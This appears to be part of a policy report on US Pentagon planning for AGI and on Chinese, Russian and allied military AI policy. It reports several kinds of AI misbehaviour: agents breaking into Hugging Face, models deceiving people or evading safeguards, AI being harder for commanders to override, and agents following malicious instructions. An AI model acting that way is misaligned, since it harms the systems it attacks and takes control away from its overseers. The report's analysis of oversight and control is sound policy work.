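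Buying from several companies protects the government when their models are roughly equal, because staff can switch to another supplier and lose little if one withdraws. This protection would be much weaker if one company's automated researchers put it far ahead of the others. NSPM-11 therefore suits the market of 2026 better than the market expected by people who believe in a decisive advantage.

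The memorandum could also conflict with slower work that Congress had already assigned. Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, along with guidelines for buying them. Basumallik and colleagues point out that nobody has explained how the two efforts will fit together.

Another gap in Section 1533 could exclude AGI from assessment. The team must assess every "major" AI system, but the definition covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and leaves out those still in research or testing. An AGI might well arrive as an expensive, secret system that only 40 planners use. The definition would exclude it but include a popular tool for summarising emails.

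### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on machines that can choose and attack targets is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each shot, so an officer could study an area, decide that a weapon is suitable and send it out to find its own targets.

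Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs takes part in both reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive them in cases of "urgent military need". These two officials chair the AI Futures Steering Committee, so they could apply its ideas on human control without waiting for a new law, but they would also be judging exceptions to rules they were supposed to strengthen.

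Since 2023, Congress has required briefings on any changes to the directive and annual reports on approved weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. NSPM-11 ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that because AI is changing so quickly.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing much of the directive into law in its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as a framework built on human responsibility that still largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. The draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate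 bill.

The details are in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it during a mission, but only "when appropriate given system design", which gives designers a way out. Before fielding a weapon, the department would have to check that its safeguards work and have a plan for monitoring it. A central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses, as aviation safety systems do. (The false report about the Chinese ship might not qualify. The repository covers AI used in autonomous weapons and lethal targeting, and the operation was a boarding.)

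The draft is a poor fit for AGI for two reasons. First, it exempts autonomous cyber tools that officials reasonably judge to be non-lethal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were of this kind, and cyberattack is where advanced AI looks most likely to matter first. Second, the draft is meant to be temporary, lasting only until the technology matures enough to need "less direct oversight". Section 1535 reflects nearly the opposite worry, that more advanced AI may be harder for commanders to override. Less supervision might be justified for a more reliable targeting program, but not for an AI that is better at planning, hacking and deception.

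### Money, staff and deadlines

The United States doesn't publish a single figure for military AI, so spending comparisons are rough. The steering committee has no budget. The four contracts of July 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones.

The larger sums go to equipment that depends little on AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion. Of that, $92 billion is above the administration's discretionary request and goes to areas such as munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding. The committee justifies the increase by citing the military operations of 2026, which showed that American munitions stocks were too small and that the forces were slow to buy new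 technology. Replacing the many missiles used in the war was evidently a stronger reason for funding than developing AGI, which nobody has built yet.

Private companies already pay for AGI research, so the Pentagon's own spending doesn't show that it considers AGI worthless. The government can benefit from $100 billion of data centres without paying for them. But no company will pay to test whether a general can override an AI during a battle, or to work out what the navy should do if China gets AGI first. Those jobs fall to the committee, and they require a few dozen good people more than billions of dollars.

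The shortage of people to check AI, already clear in the office for responsible AI, could get worse. The Senate draft would rely on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to confirm that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Deadlines give the clearest comparison, since they are public and in the same units.

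| Task | Source | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Put a new commercial model into use | January 2026 strategy | 30 days from its public release |
| Update the autonomous-weapons directive | NSPM-11 | 90 days, to 3 September 2026 |
| Update purchasing so that advanced models arrive faster | NSPM-11 | 120 days, to 3 October 2026 |
| Report on AGI and other advanced AI | Section 1535 | 13 months, to 31 January 2027 |
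| Finish a standard way of assessing models | Section 1533 | 17 months, to 1 June 2027 |
| Assess the major AI systems in use | Section 1533 | Two years, to 1 January 2028 |

Officials have days or months to acquire AI and years to finish evaluating it. Some of the difference is reasonable, because writing a good test for a general-purpose model is much harder than giving staff access to one. Basumallik and colleagues also warn that Congress sometimes sets deadlines too short for careful work. Still, the department could adopt several generations of models before it had assessed the first. A two-year assessment would have missed the whole jump in models' hacking ability between April and November 2026.

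### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The next annual defence bill gave Congress a chance to strengthen the committee or add new work on AGI. In March 2026 With Honor Action (2026), an advocacy group that works with veterans in Congress, sent senators a list of 20 provisions to consider. One would add China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. Another would make the department's chief AI officer responsible for threats from AGI as well. Both would cost little and outlast the steering committee, which expires at the end of 2027.

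*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the AI provisions in the House and Senate committee-stage bills, and neither list includes AGI or the steering committee. The House version covers AI incident reports, bans on certain AI products, faster deployment and a review of policy on autonomous weapons. According to a draft summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the review would set requirements for testing, human involvement and "rapid revalidation" after a system changes. The House would allow a year for this, compared with the 90 days in NSPM-11, but specifies in more detail what the new policy must contain.

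The Senate version has more than a dozen AI provisions. One would create a shared system for using AI agents "at scale and speed" across the department, with a plan due in January 2028. Another would require binding security standards for those agents by December 2027, including what to do when an agent takes an unauthorised action. Congress would also receive yearly figures on GenAI.mil, including the average length of the questions staff type into it. By contrast, Section 1535 requires the steering committee to send Congress only one report, with no progress updates.

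The Senate provision most relevant to AGI, though it doesn't use the term, would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about the capabilities of their most powerful models used in its contracts, and about worrying behaviour such as deception, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action". They would have 72 hours to report an acute risk to national security, including one caused by misalignment, and the defence secretary would have seven days to pass the report to Congress. Had this been law in July 2026, OpenAI might have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, if the models involved were also used in its Pentagon work.

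The same section calls for voluntary guidance on protecting models from spies and disloyal staff. That is a mild measure against theft if an American lead in AGI could decide a war, but fairly normal if the government regards AI companies as ordinary suppliers.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced that House and Senate negotiators had released their common text on 8 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a research title with sections on drone-centred reconnaissance units, test sites for small drones, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and a framework for assessing quantum computers. None of the section headings in that title mentions AGI. This is weak evidence of Congress's intentions, because the previous act put section 1535 in its cyber title, not its research title.

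### Whether AGI drives plans, budgets or force design

If every American official became certain tomorrow that AGI was at least 50 years away, the steering committee would lose much of its purpose, and fewer officials would take part in exercises like RAND's. The Pentagon would still want drones, munitions, targeting software and office agents, and nearly all its public programmes for them could continue unchanged. This suggests that the prospect of AGI has so far led to studies and a planning requirement, but little else that outsiders can see.

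The largest reorganisation under discussion is also for machines that armed forces already use. The Senate's draft would open the way to a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, alongside the combatant commands that run American operations around the world. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) says the bill would create the command, and the Arms Control Association also describes it as mandatory, but Field reads the text as permitting the command without requiring it. She notes that it would be the first combatant command organised around a specific technology, and that the Air and Space Forces Association fears it could slow the use of drones by separating them from other aircraft.

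The budget calendar makes it hard for the committee to change this quickly. The president normally sends Congress a budget in February, after the services have spent most of the previous year preparing it. A report delivered on 31 January 2027 would come too late to shape the request for fiscal 2028. The first budget it could fully affect would be the one for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028, nine months after the committee expires. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the first money planned in response to the report would arrive too late to prepare for one. The Pentagon can move some funds between programmes within a year, and Congress can pass emergency spending, but both usually need a senior official who already knows what to ask for.

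People who favour adoption could reasonably argue that the department is also preparing for AGI by adopting current AI. If an AGI appeared, forces with clean data, secure computing and staff used to working with agents could use it much sooner than forces without them. A ministry that had concentrated on AGI strategy papers instead might have a better plan but be unable to carry it out. This is a good argument for buying useful AI now, whether AGI comes in two years or 20.

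It works less well for control and for defence against a rival's AGI. Procedures built for an error-prone chatbot may fail with a system that can plan around them, and practice with GenAI.mil would not enable a president to judge whether a Chinese claim to have AGI was true. RAND's players wanted that kind of judgement, and section 1535 is the part of current law that most clearly calls on the Pentagon to develop it.

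Secret work could change this assessment. Intelligence agencies may be watching Chinese laboratories for signs of AGI, and war planners may have written options that no budget document mentions. But in September 2026 Stokes called for agencies to start such work, which suggests that he knew of no serious effort, though he might not have known of a well-hidden one.

The US-China commission also gave Congress a far more ambitious option in 2024, when it proposed a crash programme. A year later, Congress created a committee with borrowed staff. The committee's public report will be the first good evidence of whether the department takes AGI more seriously than that arrangement suggests. The report would mark a real change in policy if it named an official responsible for AGI, estimated the cost of testing human override and set a date for the first test, but not if it only surveyed technologies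 and recommended further study.

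## How China, Russia and US allies weigh AGI against AI they can use now

Much of the American argument for racing to AGI assumes that China is racing too. Researchers who read Chinese documents disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI, partly because of a single ambiguous phrase.

### A Chinese phrase with two meanings

The first two characters of the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can mean "general" or "general-purpose". An official who uses the term may therefore mean a machine that matches people at most intellectual work, or just a model that can do several tasks, such as translating, summarising and writing code. A footnote in GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* explains that translators have to choose from the context. A province that subsidises 通用人工智能 may be trying to build a machine as capable as a person, or only helping local factories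 to install chatbots.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, mentions AGI in half a sentence. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates the passage as a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's 2017 national AI plan used the same Chinese term, although Trivium calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium more plausibly reads "explore" as a cautious word, which suggests that Beijing isn't yet convinced that larger versions of today's models will lead to AGI.

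Counting uses of the phrase is therefore weak evidence, and it can miss relevant passages. The same Plan's goals for brain science include a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which sounds more like AGI than many of the local programmes that use the usual term. The Plan's chapters on the armed forces call for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces, and of ways to counter an enemy's, but don't mention general AI.

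### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, Matthew Johnson argues that China is pursuing AGI. He traces the goal from the 2017 plan through a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter AI's uncharted territory. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, tasked with building agents that have core human cognitive abilities. Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025, and that August the State Council's "AI+" plan tied advanced models to national milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson argues that frontier research and wide adoption support each other in this strategy, so China's enthusiasm for adoption isn't evidence against an interest in AGI.

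*Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, reports that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring routes to AGI besides large language models, including AI that learns by acting in the real world. Foreign analysts who watch only the largest data centres might overlook this work.

Johnson's method is weak because almost any Chinese document could confirm his conclusion. He treats official uses of the phrase as evidence of a goal, but also says Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions without using the term. Some of his examples fit the other translation better. A competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general AI" attracted more than 120 companies, which probably wanted to sell products. The AI+ plan's best-known targets are for the adoption of devices and agents that use AI, which are supposed to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

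In *Does China care about AGI?*, Kyle Chan (2026), a specialist in Chinese industrial policy, draws the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. He notes that the 2017 plan mentions AGI once, in passing, and that Xi didn't mention it when the Politburo, the party's top leadership, studied AI in April 2025. Local governments seem to use "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeably. When the Politburo used the phrase "general AI" in 2023, the party newspaper *People's Daily* defined it as the opposite of AI specialised for one task. Chan takes this to mean general-purpose AI. But the same article equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes it as able to generalise as people do and solve unfamiliar problems creatively, which is fairly close to AGI.

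Chan's evidence from what Beijing does is better than his evidence from its vocabulary, though each item allows another explanation.

| What Beijing does | How Chan reads it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits imports of Nvidia's H200 chips | A government sprinting to AGI would want as many as possible | It expects a long contest and fears that Washington will cut off supplies |
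| Leaves data centres in the hands of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent | It has no centralised crash programme | It thinks companies will reach AGI sooner than the state would |
| Encourages companies to publish their best models | It wants wide adoption more than secrecy | Chinese companies are behind and gain more than they lose by sharing |

A secret programme could exist alongside all three policies, but it would need large numbers of chips and many of the country's best researchers, and it would be harder to hide the more of them it took from companies.

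Chan also explains why Chinese leaders might not share Washington's urgency. They seem to regard AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, and many people in the Chinese industry expect to catch up quickly if an American company reaches AGI first. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that Chinese teams can rapidly copy a technical approach once somebody has shown it works. This strategy relies on China's progress speeding up a few months after the leader's, and it would fail if China lacked the chips to run the automated researchers it had copied.

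Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China in September 2025. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI and reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent. They added that American companies use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation, which is a good reason to check the companies' claims but doesn't make them false. Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged that he can't see into China's defence sector, and neither Chan nor Johnson offers evidence from inside it.

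Official language has become more dramatic since these analyses appeared. In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy. It does weaken the claim that Chinese officials treat AI as just another internet. But it isn't evidence of a race, because a government can fear an intelligence explosion without trying to cause one.

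CNAS describes AGI as moving up Beijing's list of priorities without being its "North Star", a middle position that fits the evidence best. Chinese companies are much more explicit about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has described a path beyond AGI to AI that improves itself. China could therefore get AGI even if the government never makes it a national goal. A foreign planner would then need to know how quickly China's armed forces could start using a company's model.

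### A Chinese general's essay on AGI and war

At least one part of the Chinese military establishment has thought about AGI in its full sense. In January 2025 the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a full-page essay about it by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. They introduce the Chinese term and then use the English letters "AGI", so the translation problem doesn't arise.

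Both authors teach at the PLA's National Defence University, which trains its most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, led the design of the first big computer system that the PLA used for wargames. Xi signed the order for one of Hu's military awards.

Rong and Hu think AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They expect it to disrupt ideas about war more than mechanisation or computer networks did. They concede that enthusiasts exaggerated the importance of cyberwarfare, but think AGI is different because it would also speed up science and technology.

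Much of the essay is about AGI's dangers. AGI might reduce miscalculation by giving leaders better intelligence, but it could also make them overconfident. If it favours the attacker, the best defence may be to strike first. Rong and Hu argue that AGI will deter much less if people keep control over firing, but that if AGI gets that control, machines will decide who lives and dies. They doubt that people could supervise an intelligence greater than their own, and conclude that AI must remain under human control. They also want China to prepare for a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI.

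American strategists who write about preventive war and loss of control share many of these worries, and Rong and Hu's readers were mostly serving Chinese soldiers. The essay is therefore good evidence that people who teach Chinese commanders take AGI seriously, but much weaker evidence of Chinese doctrine. It appeared in a section for debate, where editors check that articles are politically acceptable, but publication doesn't make them orders. Similarly, James Lacey teaches at a war college, but his essay on taking people out of combat decisions doesn't show what American doctrine says. The PLA's actual doctrine is mostly secret, including the outline for joint operations it issued in 2020.

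The essay also led to no visible series of articles or programmes on AGI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. It found that the PLA wants AI mainly to strengthen its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it, and to improve logistics. Many Chinese military decision-makers also recognise that connecting everything through AI could create weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

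### What the Chinese armed forces are buying

The PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers, which are better evidence of its priorities than its newspapers are. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. According to CSET's summary, the PLA asked for software to support commanders' decisions, merge data from different sensors, find American ships and submarines, counter American satellites, and make or detect deepfakes. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting with many tools instead of committing to one large system.

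The PLA wants decision aids partly because it hopes they will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. But officers who need software to make up for poor judgement are less able to notice when it is wrong. Using the aids this way is also hard to reconcile with the PLA's public message that AI can't replace commanders. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) writes that the *PLA Daily* may no longer be able to keep that promise, which it has made for years.

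More recent requests name commercial models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a unit's request for a DeepSeek model to translate, extract key information and analyse flight paths, and another request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui wanted a cyber range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". Several defence companies have also won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

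The PLA also asks for American chips. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are subject to US export controls, for research using two Chinese models. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sixteen are therefore plenty for experiments with an existing model, but training a leading model can take more than 100,000 chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware, but they can't tell how much of it the PLA obtained.

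These purchases suggest that the PLA uses AI made by others. McFaul and Bresnick say that, to their knowledge, China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories, not the government. Published requests would probably not reveal a secret AGI project, since a military hiding one wouldn't advertise for suppliers. But they show that the PLA already has a way to acquire new commercial models, and it could acquire something close to AGI the same way.

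### Remler's case for ignoring the race

In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler of CNAS (2026) argues that Washington pays too much attention to how far China is behind and should judge Chinese systems by what they can already do. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign against American power companies is a threat even if an American model could run a better one. He finds that systems from seven Chinese developers pose serious national security problems and can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks.

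His argument doesn't depend on whether Beijing wants AGI. This makes it useful for deciding how to protect a power grid next year, but less useful for judging whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, which depends on how far ahead that country is.

Remler and Chan also interpret China's habit of giving models away differently. Chan takes it as a sign that China isn't racing, while Remler sees it as a way to make other countries dependent and extend the party's reach. Both could be right, since a government might care more about selling its technology to the world than about reaching AGI first. Remler adds that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the party's requests, although practical obstacles slow the military's use of civilian technology. If he is right, Beijing would not face a public dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, but it would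 still have to get a new model working inside a large and secretive army.

He recommends that the US government publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. When he wrote, the Commerce Department had published only three, each weeks or months after the model's release.

### Britain divides the work between departments

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 treats greater use of AI and autonomy in conventional forces as an immediate priority, while none of its 62 recommendations gives the Ministry of Defence a task concerning AGI. The government promised more than £1 billion for digital capabilities, including a "Digital Targeting Web" by 2027 that would let one service strike a target that another had found. The review also suggests that the army build its fighting power from 20 percent crewed vehicles, 40 percent reusable drones and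 40 percent expendable weapons.

Other parts of the British government have addressed the subject directly. The 2021 National AI Strategy said ministers took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, said his service was considering future risks from autonomous AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control".

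Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, does most of the technical work. It tests how well models can hack and studies whether people could lose control of advanced AI. In 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also works with the defence ministry's laboratory on the risks of frontier AI. Britain therefore has better official expertise on advanced AI than most countries, but that expertise is outside the defence ministry. If the institute concluded that a new model could disable air defences, the navy and air force would still have to work out how to respond.

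### NATO and France

The public summary of NATO's revised AI strategy, from July 2024, discusses generative AI but sets no goals for AGI. It focuses on adopting AI responsibly, sharing testing methods and helping members' systems work together. One of NATO's principles for military AI, "governability", requires that people be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. NATO adopted this principle in 2021 with much simpler systems in mind, and it would be the hardest of the principles to meet with AGI.

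In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven for its military headquarters, about six months after setting out what it needed. Three months later its members agreed to aim to adopt new technology within two years. That is slow by American standards, since the Pentagon now wants to use new commercial models within 30 days of release, but NATO has to satisfy 32 governments.

France puts more emphasis on independence. Its 2019 military AI strategy lists seven priorities, including intelligence, logistics, cyber defence and robotics, but not AGI. France refuses to leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine, and Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said in 2019 that the Terminator would not march in the Bastille Day parade. France does allow weapons with some autonomy under human command.

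In 2024 France's defence ministry set up an agency for defence AI with a planned budget of about €300 million a year. The agency has a classified supercomputer near Paris, and the ministry has signed an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral. Most other US allies have no such alternative to American models. But France still relies partly on an American supplier for hardware, because the supercomputer came from a partnership between Orange, a French telecoms company, and the American firm Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

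### Russia names AGI but buys drones

Russia's national AI strategy, which President Vladimir Putin approved in 2019, is more explicit about AGI than the British, French and NATO defence documents. It uses the phrase "universal (strong) artificial intelligence" for a system that could solve varied problems and think and adapt like a person. It lists creating such a system as one aim of basic research and warns that success could do harm as well as good. However, the strategy is a civilian document and gives the armed forces no role in building one.

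Russia's armed forces have mostly used AI to make drones harder to jam. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian attack drone called the V2U, which uses AI to find its targets, carried a Chinese minicomputer built around an American Nvidia module. Russia has far less computing power than the United States or China, sanctions make good chips hard to buy, and many programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin's 2017 remark to schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, which foreign commentators have quoted ever since, is therefore a poor guide to Russian policy.

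Russia therefore has good reason to emphasise adoption, whatever its leaders think about AGI. It can improve a drone within weeks and test it against a real enemy, but it has little chance of being first to AGI. Its nuclear arsenal also gives it some protection if another country develops AGI. Russia's military planning is largely secret, so the country's leaders may be more worried about AGI than the public documents suggest.

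### Depending on someone else's AI

America's allies face a harder choice over AI than the United States or China does. The best models come from American companies, the best models that anyone can download come from Chinese ones, and every option open to an ally has a serious weakness.

| Choice | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use an American model through the cloud | Access to some of the most capable AI | The company or the US government can cut it off |
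| Download a Chinese model | Low price, and nobody can switch it off | Hidden flaws or political bias, and weaker performance |
| Build a national or European model | More control over its design and use | High cost, probably weaker performance, and imported chips |

The fear of a cut-off is reasonable. In March 2025 the US briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, which also lost access to some commercial satellite images supplied through the US government. An army that planned its supplies, targets and air defence with one American model would lose much more if it were cut off. It could keep a second model ready, but its staff would have to practise with both.

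Even so, Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). The article adds that the supply chain for AI software is very hard to audit. A defence ministry could ban Chinese models and still find one inside a contractor's maintenance software. Remler says that agents based on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, so an enemy might be able to turn such an agent against its user.

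These worries are encouraging more countries to build their own AI. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) challenges the common assumption that no other country can catch up with the United States and China, arguing that defence spending and the desire for independence may eventually produce several centres of AI development and a more fragmented market. This would be less efficient, since several countries would pay to build similar models, but a US ally might accept the extra expense as insurance.

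How much insurance an ally needs depends on what AGI would do. If military advantage comes mainly from adopting AI well, an ally can manage with a model several months behind the best, as long as its forces use it properly and nobody can take it away. One of Mistral's models or a well-tested downloadable model may then be good enough. If the first state with AGI gains a decisive advantage, no ally could close the gap alone, and an ally's security would depend on how that state chose to treat it. Most allies would much prefer that state to be the United States, but they would still have to trust American presidents they had no part in electing.

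Allies could also suffer from a race they don't control. Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain showed that a country can become a target partly because of the American data centres on its soil. European governments competing to host such centres face the same risk. Allies also take no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing, which could settle rules on warnings or military AI that affect everyone else.

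A few allies have leverage, but they have trouble using it against Washington. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes a large share of those chips. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed ASML in 2018 to sell one of these machines to a Chinese customer. After American pressure, the government let the licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine. Britain's influence comes from expertise. Leading American companies let its institute test some of their models before release, which gives British officials early warning of new dangers and sometimes a chance to get them fixed. But the companies do this voluntarily and could stop if the US government told them to keep an AGI secret.
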